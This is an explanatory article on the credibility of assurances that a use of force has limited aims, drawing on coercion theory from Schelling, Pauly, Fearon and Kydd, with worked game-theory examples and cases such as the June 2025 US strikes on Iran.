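# Credibility of assurances that a use of force has limited aims

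## What is an assurance of limited aims, and what is it for?

Early on 22 June 2025, American bombers and a submarine struck three nuclear sites in Iran. Later that day the US secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, told reporters that the mission "was not and has not been about regime change".

Hegseth's words come from the press conference transcript that Iran Watch published as *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs...* (2025). They are an assurance of limited aims, meaning a promise, spoken or implied, that force will stop at a stated limit. Limited aims are goals that leave the other state's government, territory and future power largely intact. An attacker gives the assurance to influence what the other state does next, usually hoping that it will give way or at least not hit back. But an attacker planning to overthrow the Iranian government would have had good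 reason to use the same words.

Political scientists study such promises as part of the theory of coercion. Much of that theory's vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Many writers call the state that threatens or uses force the "coercer" or "challenger", but "attacker" is plainer. The state it threatens or strikes is the target.

### The promise inside a threat

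Brute force takes, destroys or blocks something, and it succeeds if the attacker is strong enough. Coercion works on the target's decisions by threatening pain, or more pain. Schelling's test for telling them apart, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, is that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration from the victim. An army can seize a hill by brute force, but it cannot make a government sign a treaty that way. He added that for violence to coerce, it has to be "avoidable by accommodation".

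Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make the target do something or stop what it is already doing. A state can deter by preparing its response and waiting, but to compel, it has to make the first move and often has to keep hurting the target until it complies.

Deterrent and compellent threats both contain a promise. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling gives the example of a man with a gun who says "One more step and I shoot". The threat deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't", because otherwise he gains nothing by stopping. In deterrence, this promise becomes more credible with each day that nobody steps forward and nobody shoots. Compellence is harder because "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" also requires a promise not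 to come back and demand a second mile. Schelling thought an attacker could hardly demonstrate that in advance without a long record of keeping its word. The demand is also vaguer than "Stop where you are", because "go back" doesn't specify how far.

In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) uses the term "coercive assurance" for a promise, made alongside a threat, not to punish the target once it has met the demand. In the usual diagram of a coercive encounter, the attacker makes a threat and the target concedes or defies. If the target defies, the attacker either punishes it or backs down. A concession ends the encounter peacefully. Pauly adds a choice for the attacker after the concession, because the target knows that the attacker can still punish it then.

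An assurance matters because a threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying makes punishment less likely. Let *c* be the harm the attacker threatens and *v* what the target would lose by complying. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if the target defies and *q* the chance if it complies. A target that weighs only these things complies when *v* + *qc* < *pc*, or *v* < (*p* − *q*)*c*. If it is 95 percent sure of punishment whether it defies or complies, the threat is highly credible but gives it no reason to comply. *Why U.S. Power Does Not Deter Challenges* (Monteiro 2010) puts the same condition in words, saying that the target must expect punishment "if and only if" it defies. The assurance need not be perfect, as Pauly also notes. When the threatened harm is very large, even a modest gap between *p* and *q* can be enough.

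Iraq in the 1990s illustrates how a state has little reason to comply with demands if it expects to be punished either way. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro quote the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz telling United Nations weapons inspectors that, whether or not Iraq carried out their demands, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Pauly quotes captured records in which Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

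Schelling warned that strategists dwell on what they will do if the adversary misbehaves and say too little about what behavior would satisfy them. US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 show the same imbalance. Pauly counted, on average, about thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in them.

### After the first bomb has fallen

An assurance of limited aims can still matter after the shooting starts, as it did in the June 2025 case. Wrecking the enrichment plant at Fordow was brute force and required no Iranian decision, but what Washington wanted next did require one. Hegseth repeated President Trump's warning that any retaliation would meet "force far greater" than that of the night before, which was a deterrent threat. He also complained that Iran had refused to give up enrichment and called on it to negotiate, which was a compellent demand. Neither gave Iran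 a reason to comply if it expected the bombing to go on regardless.

A target in this position can absorb the blow, retaliate in a measured way, or fight for survival with everything it has. The choice depends heavily on what it thinks the attacker wants. Absorbing the blow is sensible if the raid is over. Measured retaliation can suit a government that believes the attacker will stop but wants to deter another raid. A government that expects to fall anyway gains nothing from restraint and may lose the weapons it holds back. Schelling saw the same danger in deterrence, where an enemy who believes the attack is coming regardless has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. Pauly adds that an attacker who has already begun to inflict pain must promise to stop, which is harder to make believable than a promise never to start.

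A stated limit also does not guarantee that the target will hold back. On 7 May 2025 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. The Indian Ministry of Defence, in *Operation Sindoor* (2025), called the action "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said that it had hit no Pakistani military facilities. According to *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against military targets around at least fifteen Indian towns and bases the following night. Pakistan may have disbelieved the Indian statement. It may equally have believed it and still retaliated, since even a credible assurance about how far the attacker means to go does not undo the harm already done.

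### What an attacker can limit

"Limited" can mean several things, and an attacker may keep one limit while breaking another.

An attacker can promise a territorial limit, such as a border, a river or an island. This works better when there is a natural stopping place. Schelling imagined a Western force moving to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian rising of 1956, and asked whether its advance would have ended at the city, at Hungary's border or somewhere beyond. An attacker can also promise to limit how long it will fight. Hegseth told reporters that the Iran operation was "most certainly not open ended", though he added at once that this did not restrict America's ability to respond. India's statement limited the targets. Hegseth's remark about regime change concerned the government's survival, which is probably the limit that the target state's leaders care about most.

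The target can check some of these limits sooner than others. It can see within hours which buildings the bombs hit, but it can confirm a limit on duration only by waiting. It cannot confirm a promise to leave the government alone while the attacker still has the means to break it.

The last kind of limit concerns a capability, usually a weapons program, which an attacker may want to delay or to end. At the June briefing, Hegseth described both aims. He gave the purpose as to "destroy or severely degrade" the Iranian program, said that Iran's nuclear ambitions "have been obliterated", and later said "we set that back". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke only of degrading it. Delay is in one sense the more modest aim, but it gives the attacker a reason to return each time the target rebuilds, which can mean an indefinite series of raids. Ending the program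 could in principle remove that reason, but it may require inspections, occupation or a different government.

### Three doubts

A target that hears an assurance has to judge whether the attacker wants more now, whether it will want more later, and whether it can restrain its allies and its own hawks. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

The first doubt about an assurance is whether it is sincere. Pauly points out that an attacker already set on war can use coercive diplomacy to hide its plans, because troops massing on a border look much the same whether they are there to support bargaining or to invade. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided to fight. Words alone do little to remove this doubt because they are usually cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define this as talk that does not directly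 affect anyone's payoffs. A costly signal is an act that would be worse for an attacker with unlimited aims than for one with limited aims. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a would-be liar must stand to lose from the act, while an honest sender may lose little or nothing.

The second doubt is that the attacker, even if sincere now, will later have reason to break its promise. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives this commitment problem as one of two main explanations of why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. The target's concession may itself create the reason. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also handed over its border fortifications. A target that admits to a secret program may reveal more than the attacker suspected, which invites new demands. The attacker may also decide to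 make an example of a target that has already given way. During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, Henry Kissinger still argued for air strikes as a lesson to others after Cambodia had released the captured American crew.

Aims can also change during a war. Schelling observed that starting a coercive campaign brings surprises and tempts the attacker to revise its goals halfway through. Eight months after the June 2025 strikes, a much wider war had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hegseth again denied that regime change was the purpose but added that "the regime sure did change", as PBS News reported in *Hegseth insists the Iran conflict is 'not Iraq' and is 'not endless'*. The later war shows why a target might discount even an honest statement of the attacker's current aims, though it does not prove that Hegseth lied in June.

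The third doubt is whether the state giving an assurance can control others whose actions could undermine it. In 1757 a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, surrendered to the French general Montcalm on agreed terms. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, did not accept those terms, and some attacked the British columns as they marched out. In Pauly's reading, the French had meant to keep their word but lost control. Legislatures can cause similar trouble. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, which also restricted his power to reward a concession. Iran faced a similar problem in June 2025. Israel had been bombing the country for more than a week before the American raid, and a statement about American aims did not by itself limit Israel's.

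Some attackers warn that they won't be able to control the violence once it starts. Schelling quotes Hitler threatening the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, with what would follow once German forces moved: "No one will be able to hinder the vengeance, not even myself." Such a warning makes the threat more frightening but any promise of restraint afterwards less credible, a trade-off that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

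### Other listeners and other promises

The target is seldom the only audience for an assurance. It may have a patron, a stronger state that protects it and must decide whether to treat the quarrel as its own. When President Kennedy announced the naval quarantine of Cuba in October 1962, he addressed the Soviet Union directly and expressed concern for the Cubans. Moscow's reply the next day treated the affair as an American affront to Cuba. Schelling read the reply as an attempt to loosen a Soviet commitment, since Moscow would be less obliged to fight over a quarrel between Washington and Havana.

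Assurances also reach the attacker's own public. Hegseth said "not open ended" in reply to a reporter who had asked what he would say to veterans worried about another long war in the Middle East. The answer may be true, but it gives Tehran little evidence of US aims, because a government with a war-weary electorate would want to say it whether or not it was true. Hegseth also said that Iran was receiving private messages through several channels, and those did not have to please a domestic audience.

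A state that gives a coercive assurance intends to harm the target on a certain condition, and wants the target to believe that the harm will come if the condition is met and not otherwise. Coercive assurance is easy to confuse with two kinds of reassurance. A state may reassure a rival in peacetime that it means no harm, for example through a non-aggression pact or a pledge of neutrality, or it may promise to defend an ally.

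In Yoder's comparison, a state reassuring a rival plays down the conflict between their goals, while a state bargaining under threat plays it up, and may even pretend to want more than it does to win larger concessions. An attacker giving an assurance is in an awkward position because it has to signal enough hostility to carry out its threat if the target refuses, but not so much that it would carry out the threat even if the target complied. If the attacker has recently exaggerated its demands, the target has to decide whether to believe those demands or the assurance.

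## When does a statement of limited aims tell the target anything?

Suppose an air raid has just destroyed a state's only weapons plant, and the attacker announces that it wants nothing more. The target can accept the strike, or it can resist by retaliating and preparing for a long war. The attacker is either limited, and will stop at the plant, or unlimited, and will go on until the government falls. The target can't tell which, so it has to act on the probability *p* it assigns to the attacker being limited.

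The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are costs to the target, so lower is better.

| | Attacker is limited | Attacker is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Target accepts the strike | 10 | 100 |
| Target resists | 40 | 70 |

Accepting leads to a smaller loss than resisting if the raid is over, but a larger one if it is the start of a war. If *p* is the probability that the raid is over, the expected loss from accepting is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*. The expected loss from resisting is 40*p* + 70(1 − *p*), or 70 − 30*p*. Accepting is better only when *p* is above 0.5.

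Suppose the target starts at *p* = 0.4. Its expected loss is then 64 if it accepts and 58 if it resists, so it resists. The attacker's announcement doesn't change this. A limited attacker would make it because it is true, and an unlimited attacker would make it to keep the target from resisting. Since the target would hear the same words from either, *p* stays at 0.4 and it still resists. A limited attacker therefore faces a war even though it told the truth.

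Now suppose limited attackers always take a certain act and unlimited attackers take it one time in five. Out of 100 attackers, all 40 limited ones and 12 of the 60 unlimited ones take it. Since 40 of these 52 attackers are limited, *p* rises to about 0.77 when the target sees the act. The target's expected loss is now about 31 if it accepts and about 47 if it resists, so it accepts.

The general rule is easier to use with odds than with probabilities:

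odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a limited attacker would send the signal, divided by the chance that an unlimited one would. In the example, the odds that the attacker is limited start at 2 to 3, and the act has a ratio of 5, which raises them to 10 to 3. The target learns nothing from the announcement because its ratio is 1, which leaves the odds at 2 to 3.

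A signal that convinces one target may not convince another that starts out more suspicious. At *p* = 0.1 the odds are 1 to 9, and an act with a ratio of 5 raises *p* only to about 0.36. Two such acts would raise it to about 0.74 if they were independent, but an attacker willing to make sacrifices for one deception may well have planned a second.

The threshold can also change. It is 0.5 here because both possible mistakes, resisting a limited attacker and accepting an unlimited one, add 30 to the target's losses. If the target's leaders expect to die if an unlimited attacker wins, they might lose 250 instead of 100 by accepting one. The threshold then rises to about 0.86, and the act that persuaded them before no longer does.

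The "one time in five" depends on what an unlimited attacker would lose by copying the act. It will copy the act if it would lose less than it would gain from a passive target, so the ratio stays high only when most unlimited attackers would lose more than they would gain.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can attach a cost to a message. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front that can't be recovered, as when a government mobilizes troops. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that carries a cost only if it is later broken. The standard example is an audience cost, the domestic political penalty for going back on a public commitment.

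In Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. One attraction of tying hands is that a leader who keeps the commitment incurs no penalty. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his models do not explain. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) presents a model in which leaders sometimes bluff because mobilization has both effects. It sinks costs, since it costs money whatever happens, and it ties hands, since it raises the chance of winning a war.

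Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two mechanisms based on when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does next. Installment costs arise in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs come first, but the sender can recoup them by doing what it said it would do. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. An attacker promising restraint might take on a reducible cost by, for example, depositing money with a third party that returns it once the attacker's forces have gone home.

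Most of this theory is about resolve, meaning willingness to fight for a demand. A target that doubts the attacker's resolve can learn a lot from a mobilization, since a bluffer would be less willing to mobilize. The target in the example has no such doubt, because the attacker has already destroyed the plant. Attackers with limited and unlimited aims were both willing to fight for that much, so evidence of resolve may not help the target tell which type it faces.

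Massing a large army can even make the target less confident that the attacker's aims are limited, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma. If attackers with unlimited aims always mass a large army and those with limited aims do so half the time, the ratio is 0.5, and a target that sees the army lowers *p*, the probability that the aims are limited, from 0.4 to 0.25.

Yoder points out that extra troops are useful to a state that means to fight, which partly offsets the burden of sending an honest signal of resolve. Signals of restraint, however, usually make the sender weaker, even when it is honest. Suppose, then, that only one limited attacker in five is willing to take the restraining act, and one unlimited attacker in twenty-five. The ratio of these rates is still 5, and a target that sees the act will still accept. But four-fifths of limited attackers never send the signal, and a target facing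 one of them lowers *p* slightly to 0.36 and resists.

An honest attacker could show restraint while giving up less by tying its hands, if it could find a way to do so. A leader can publicly pledge to go no further, though experiments suggest that voters punish broken assurances less than broken threats, if at all. Yoder also cites Fearon's warning that tied hands work less well over long periods, because leaders and circumstances change. This matters a great deal for a promise not to return in five years and bomb a rebuilt plant.

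### Acts that could signal restraint

A useful signal of restraint gives up something that an unlimited attacker badly needs and a limited one can do without.

A statement of limited aims may tell the target something if the attacker gives up surprise to make it. An attacker that warns the target or its patron beforehand, as the United States warned Russia before striking a Syrian air base in 2017, lets people and equipment move out of the way. An attacker that hoped to kill the leadership or destroy the air force on the ground would lose much more by this than one that wanted to wreck a building. The warning has to cover targets that matter, though, because an attacker with unlimited aims loses almost nothing by giving an hour's notice of a strike on an empty warehouse if its next wave comes unannounced.

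An attacker can also make its statement more credible by leaving forces behind. If it sends a few bombers and keeps its ground troops far from the border, the target's own intelligence service can see that the troops are absent. An attacker with unlimited aims would find this hard to imitate, because a force that small can't overthrow a government, at least until reinforcements arrive.

However, the target may take the same evidence as a sign of weakness. During the 2011 intervention in Libya, President Obama said publicly that the United States would not send ground troops. Sechser argues in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that this removed any doubt about the limits of American resolve, and that Muammar Qaddafi held out because he knew those limits. Libyan rebels with NATO air support still overthrew and killed him that year. The pledge limited the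 means the United States would use, but a target can't safely infer limited aims from limited means when someone else can supply ground troops.

Stopping while winning is probably the most informative of these acts. Yoder's argument about states that behave well while constrained suggests why. The target learns little when an army halts because it has run out of fuel, since the army would have halted whatever its government wanted. But few attackers with unlimited aims would halt with an open road to the capital. This evidence comes late, however, because the target has to decide whether to resist while the attacker is still advancing, and for the first few days a halt looks much like a pause to resupply.

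Scholars of peacetime reassurance have a longer list of signals. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) mentions cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand, buying mainly defensive weapons and joining institutions that constrain a state's behavior. Most of these take years, which is too long to help a government under bombardment.

A target may also misread why an attacker shows restraint. An attacker that spares the oil fields may have limited aims, or it may want the oil. Yoder calls this problem issue ambiguity and notes that hostile states exploit it. In the 1930s Nazi Germany concealed its aim of wider conquest by presenting its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans, which mattered less to Britain and France.

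### Starting small

If a convincing signal is too risky for an honest state to send, the two sides can begin with smaller signals. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models this process, and its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

The model has two states that each choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, and a hostile state would rather exploit it. In the version that Yoder and Haynes set out, the payoffs are these:

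| Outcome | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Let *t* be each state's trust, the probability it assigns to the other being benign. If they meet only once, a benign state expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from refusing. Cooperating is better only when *t* is above 0.5. With trust at 0.4, two benign states would both refuse and end up in a conflict neither wanted. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

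Kydd solves this by adding an earlier round with different stakes. The factor α scales the first-round payoffs, so α = 0.5 means the first issue is half as important as the second. A hostile state that hides its nature by cooperating in the first round gives up α, whichever type of state it faces. In return, it gets a chance *t* of exploiting a benign partner in the second round, which is worth 2. It will therefore show its hostility in the first round if α is greater than 2*t*.

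A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if the partner is hostile. When its trust *t*, the probability it assigns to the partner being benign, is below 0.5, it expects to lose α(1 − 2*t*) in that round. It also has a chance *t* of second-round cooperation worth 2, so it takes the risk if α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

Between those two limits, benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't, so each side learns the other's type. With trust at 0.4, this happens for any α between 0.8 and 4. With trust at 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. It never disappears, because cooperating exposes both types to the same loss if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile type also gives up the gains from exploiting the other side.

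Kydd applied the argument to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals of Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe persuaded American leaders in a way his speeches alone had not. An attacker might try something similar on a smaller scale, perhaps by halting its raids for a week in exchange for a partial concession. The halt has to be long enough to hurt an attacker that wants to keep its momentum, but short enough that an attacker with limited aims won't worry about the target rearming. The argument doesn't fit this case perfectly, because Kydd's two states move at the same time and run the same risks, while a target under bombardment is usually more exposed than its attacker.

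Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. The software paired players at random, assigned each a type and told each player the chance that their partner was benign. After the first round, the players guessed their partner's type and earned fifty cents for a correct guess.

As Kydd expected, cooperative signals were more informative when the stakes were higher. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of these signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Since about half of all players were benign, a benign player was less than 1.5 times as likely as another player to send the signal at the lowest stakes, and almost 6 times as likely at the highest. Players also became more trusting after a signal when the stakes were higher.

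But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Even with high initial trust and the best choice of stakes, only 54 percent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. With low initial trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict at middling stakes. Some players refused to cooperate in the first round even when cooperating was to their advantage, and these players also learned less from their partner's cooperation. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players who had cooperated. Governments may reason better than students playing for a dollar, but they also have more to lose. An attacker may need a stronger signal to persuade real leaders than it would need to persuade the model's perfectly rational players.

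### When the target needs no assurance

Sometimes the attacker does not need to reassure the target. If the target lost 60 instead of 100 by accepting an unlimited attacker's strike, it would lose less by accepting than by resisting in both columns of the first table. It would then accept regardless of what it believed about the attacker's aims.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, give a more general account, modeling two states that are dividing something they both want. There is usually a range of divisions that both prefer to war. A threat helps a state get a better deal within that range by raising the minimum it will accept, so threats are useful in most disputes. Assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them, which happens under two conditions.

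One condition is that the two sides value intermediate outcomes too little for compromise to appeal to them, as may happen with half of a sacred city or a partly dismantled deterrent. The other is shifting power, where a concession weakens the target, as the loss of the Sudetenland weakened Czechoslovakia. Kydd and McManus use this case to discuss false assurances. Hitler called the territory his last demand in Europe in September 1938, but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

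Yoder draws two further requirements from this work. The target must be unsure how far the attacker's ambitions go, and the attacker must prefer lowering its own demands to fighting. An attacker whose ambitions are too large would not benefit from giving an assurance it had to honor.

A weapons program fits the shifting-power condition well, because a state that gives up its deterrent is easier to attack afterwards. In disputes over such programs, assurances matter most and a liar has the most to gain from giving one. Kydd and McManus assume that leaders are punished at home for breaking an assurance, which allows the assurance to be credible. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this punishment is reliable, and regard it as at best an indirect source of credibility.

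### When cheap talk can inform

An attacker gives up almost nothing by stating limited aims, but the target can sometimes learn from the statement anyway. In the first example the target learns nothing, because both types of attacker want the same response from it. If they want different responses, the target can learn from words alone.

Suppose half of all unlimited attackers want the target to retaliate because they need a pretext for a wider war. They have no reason to calm the target, so they stay silent or issue insults. The announcement now has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises *p* from 0.4 to about 0.57, and the target accepts, even though the attacker gives up nothing by making it. Partly shared interests can also make statements believable on narrower matters. Two air forces that both want to avoid an accidental collision can usually believe what the other says about its flight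 paths, even if they believe nothing else.

A state's words can also be informative when it has to choose what to ask for. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that says it cares much more about one issue is less likely to get anything on the other, and this sacrifice makes the statement believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which helped convince the Soviet Union that the Americans would stand firm over Berlin.

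An attacker that says it cares about an enrichment plant and not about missiles makes a similar sacrifice, because it will then find it harder to demand the missiles. But Yoder argues that such a statement is informative only between states that already know they are adversaries and are bargaining over terms. An attacker that wants the target to lower its guard has an incentive to name a small issue and hide the large one.

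Privacy may also help. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) reviews several ways that talk can change beliefs even when it requires no direct sacrifice from the speaker, and cites Shuhei Kurizaki's finding that states sometimes threaten in private to avoid stirring up the public in the threatened country. The same discretion could make it easier for a target's leaders to accept an assurance without humiliation, but it does not show whether the attacker's aims are really limited.

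A statement of limited aims may also tell the target something if the attacker values its reputation for honesty. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2003) models states that face repeated disputes. In the model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and to get what it wants for some time afterwards. A state that expects it will need to be believed in later disputes therefore has a reason to tell the truth now, even though making the statement requires no sacrifice.

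The strength of that reason depends on how much the attacker would gain by lying. Suppose it would gain 20 from a lie and lose 5 in each later dispute where the lie causes others to disbelieve it. Honesty is then the better choice if the lie would cause disbelief in more than four disputes. If the attacker would gain 200, the lie would have to cause disbelief in more than forty. Permanently removing a hostile government is closer to the second case, so an attacker's concern for its reputation probably protects a target better in routine disputes than when the target's survival is at stake. The attacker also has this reason to be honest only if it expects others to recognize the lie. If it widens its war six months later, it can say that its original statement was sincere but circumstances changed, and other states may be unable to prove otherwise.

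## Why do strong attackers find it harder to reassure?

Most threats by powerful states fail. In the studies Pauly collects, 18, 29 or 31 percent of American threats succeeded, depending on the study, and states that outspent their targets on arms got what they demanded 36 percent of the time. The American figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't show a trend. A failed threat can also precede a successful war. Sechser notes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that Iraq ignored the American demand to leave Kuwait and that US forces then drove it out in six weeks. But Washington would have preferred to get the same result without fighting.

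Pauly argues, as do Cebul and colleagues, that when threats fail, the targets often believe the threat but doubt the promise to stop. The more obvious explanation, that targets don't believe the threat, fits the United States poorly, since it can bomb almost anyone and has often done so.

### Why theorists took the promise for granted

Scholars who model bargaining have often left out the attacker's choice of whether to punish a target that has given in. They reason that punishment also hurts the punisher, so a state that has got what it wanted won't inflict it. Pauly objects that this reasoning treats the attacker as a single actor whose preferences stay the same.

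The assumption looked safe during the Cold War, when strategists worried mostly about deterrence between two superpowers. Each could destroy the other, and neither had much reason to attack a rival that was behaving as it wished. Cebul and colleagues argue that this changed when the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States turned to compelling much weaker states, which can do little if a strong state breaks its word.

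American officials have long made more threats than assurances. Pauly counts thirteen threats for every coercive assurance in US strategy documents. He reports that Kydd and McManus found nearly twenty times as many threats as assurances in presidential statements about the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1989. The strategy documents also contain more than nine times as many promises to allies as coercive assurances, so the shortage of coercive assurances does not reflect a general reluctance to make promises.

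### How strength cuts both ways

The assurance dilemma can develop gradually as an attacker grows stronger, because the attacker becomes more likely to carry out its threat but also has less to stop it from attacking a target that has complied. The dilemma can also develop suddenly, when an attacker strengthens a threat by giving up control over whether it is carried out. An attacker could prove that it won't attack by destroying its means of doing so, but then it could no longer make a credible threat.

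Suppose a target expects punishment with probability 0.6 if it defies an attacker and 0.1 if it complies. Complying cuts the risk by 0.5, so if the threatened harm is 100, the target should give up anything it values at less than 50. Now suppose the attacker doubles its forces and the target raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.6. The threat is more believable, but complying cuts the risk by only 0.35, so the target will give up only what it values at less than 35. If the larger force could also do twice the harm, however, that figure would be 70.

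Strength doesn't always make coercion harder. Cebul and colleagues argue that it makes threats more credible and assurances less credible, and they found both effects in a survey experiment, but they leave the net effect open. A stronger threat also doesn't have to weaken the assurance. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly attributed the idea of a simple trade-off to earlier scholars and proposed an alternative. His book describes several ways to strengthen the assurance while keeping the threat.

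### Why targets expect punishment anyway

States mostly coerce rivals, with whom they usually have many disputes. If the attacker threatens the same punishment over every dispute, a target that gives way on one may gain nothing, because it could still be punished over the others. Schelling noticed this with his children, who defied him if they saw he was "mad already".

Pauly gives a recent example. In August 2023, Iran agreed to free five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its oil revenue that was frozen in South Korean banks. The money went to Qatar and the detainees went home. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked southern Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again, so Iran lost access to it because of the attack, even though it had kept its side of the deal.

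Pauly's remedy is to give each demand its own punishment, which the attacker can lift separately. An attacker bent on punishment is less likely to make the political effort this takes, so the effort gives the target some evidence that the attacker has other aims. Separating punishments is easier with sanctions than with bombing, because a government under air attack over both its missiles and its enrichment plant can't easily tell which raids would stop if it gave up the plant.

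Many targets also face more than one attacker. Suppose a state wants a target to stop enriching uranium, but its ally wants the target's government gone. Even if the target stops enriching, the ally may attack anyway. Pauly calls such an ally a spoiler. Strong states recruit coalitions to make their threats more severe, and any new member may be a spoiler. The attacker can buy spoilers off or keep them out of the talks until there is a deal, since it is easier to prevent a bargain than to undo one. An attacker that secretly wants a war has little reason to restrain an ally that wants one too.

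A target may also fear what its concession would reveal. A state that admits to past cheating may only convince others that it is hiding more, a problem that Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of nuclear programs, calls the cheater's dilemma. Even an attacker that sincerely promises restraint may change its mind when it sees the size of the program. The attacker can address this fear by telling the target what it already knows, because a state will more readily admit to what others can prove. American and British officials used this approach with Libya in 2003. It suits an attacker planning an air strike less well, because the target could move whatever it learns the attacker has found.

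Pauly counts 21 attempts to coerce states over nuclear weapons programs and finds concessions in 15, or 71 percent, compared with an average of about 35 percent in other fields. He attributes part of the difference to inventive assurances. But he counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a temporary one, and he doesn't treat the success rate itself as evidence for his theory.

### Winning cheaply and wanting more

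Even an attacker with one demand, no allies and full knowledge of the target's program may break its promise, because the target's concession can change what the attacker is able to get. Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995, and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The attacker would win a war with probability 0.5, and fighting would inflict losses worth 0.1 on each side. Each therefore expects 0.4 from a war, and both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. But if any deal requires the target to hand over a border fortress that raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.8, the attacker can then expect 0.7 from a war. It will accept no less in a later deal, which leaves the target at most 0.3. The target does better by fighting now, when it can expect 0.4.

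Both would rather divide the prize equally and stop there, and the attacker may honestly intend to. But nothing stops it from demanding more once it has the fortress. In this example, the target fights whenever the attacker's chance of winning would rise by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the rise is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. If the fortress had raised the chance only to 0.65, the target could have kept as much as 0.45, and a deal would have been possible. War can start this way even when neither side is uncertain about the other.

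The concession can also be economic. Pauly describes how Hawaii's sugar industry came to depend on American buyers after an 1876 trade agreement. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States demanded exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

An easy victory can tempt an attacker to go further even if the concession itself changes nothing. Suppose an attacker expected to lose ten aircraft destroying a weapons plant and lost none. It may have sincerely promised to stop there because it thought going further would bring heavy losses, but it now has reason to think otherwise. The target can foresee this before the raid, so it may doubt even a promise that the attacker means.

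The fortress version of the problem is often small for a very strong attacker, because a fortress can't add much to a 95 percent chance of winning. Giving up a nuclear deterrent is different, since it can turn a war that the attacker would never risk into one it would almost certainly win. Cebul and colleagues treat the commitment problem as a stark case of a more general one, which is that a state that is already strong enough can make new demands whether or not the last concession made it stronger.

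Pauly distinguishes fear of immediate punishment from fear of punishment years later. A government under sanctions may accept a deal it expects a future president to break, because it gets some relief in the meantime. It has little reason to accept a deal if it expects the sanctions never to be lifted. Yoder adds that a rising state's growing power makes its threats more believable, because it will be more willing to fight later, but also makes its present good behavior a poorer guide to what it will do.

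### Refusing in order to look tough

A target may also refuse because giving in would show the attacker how far it can be pushed. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states resist strong ones partly to protect their reputations. His example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border, to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His negotiators went over a map asking "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that the Soviets were testing how much Finland would concede, and refused to cooperate. Finland fought for more than three months and then ceded more than Stalin had first demanded.

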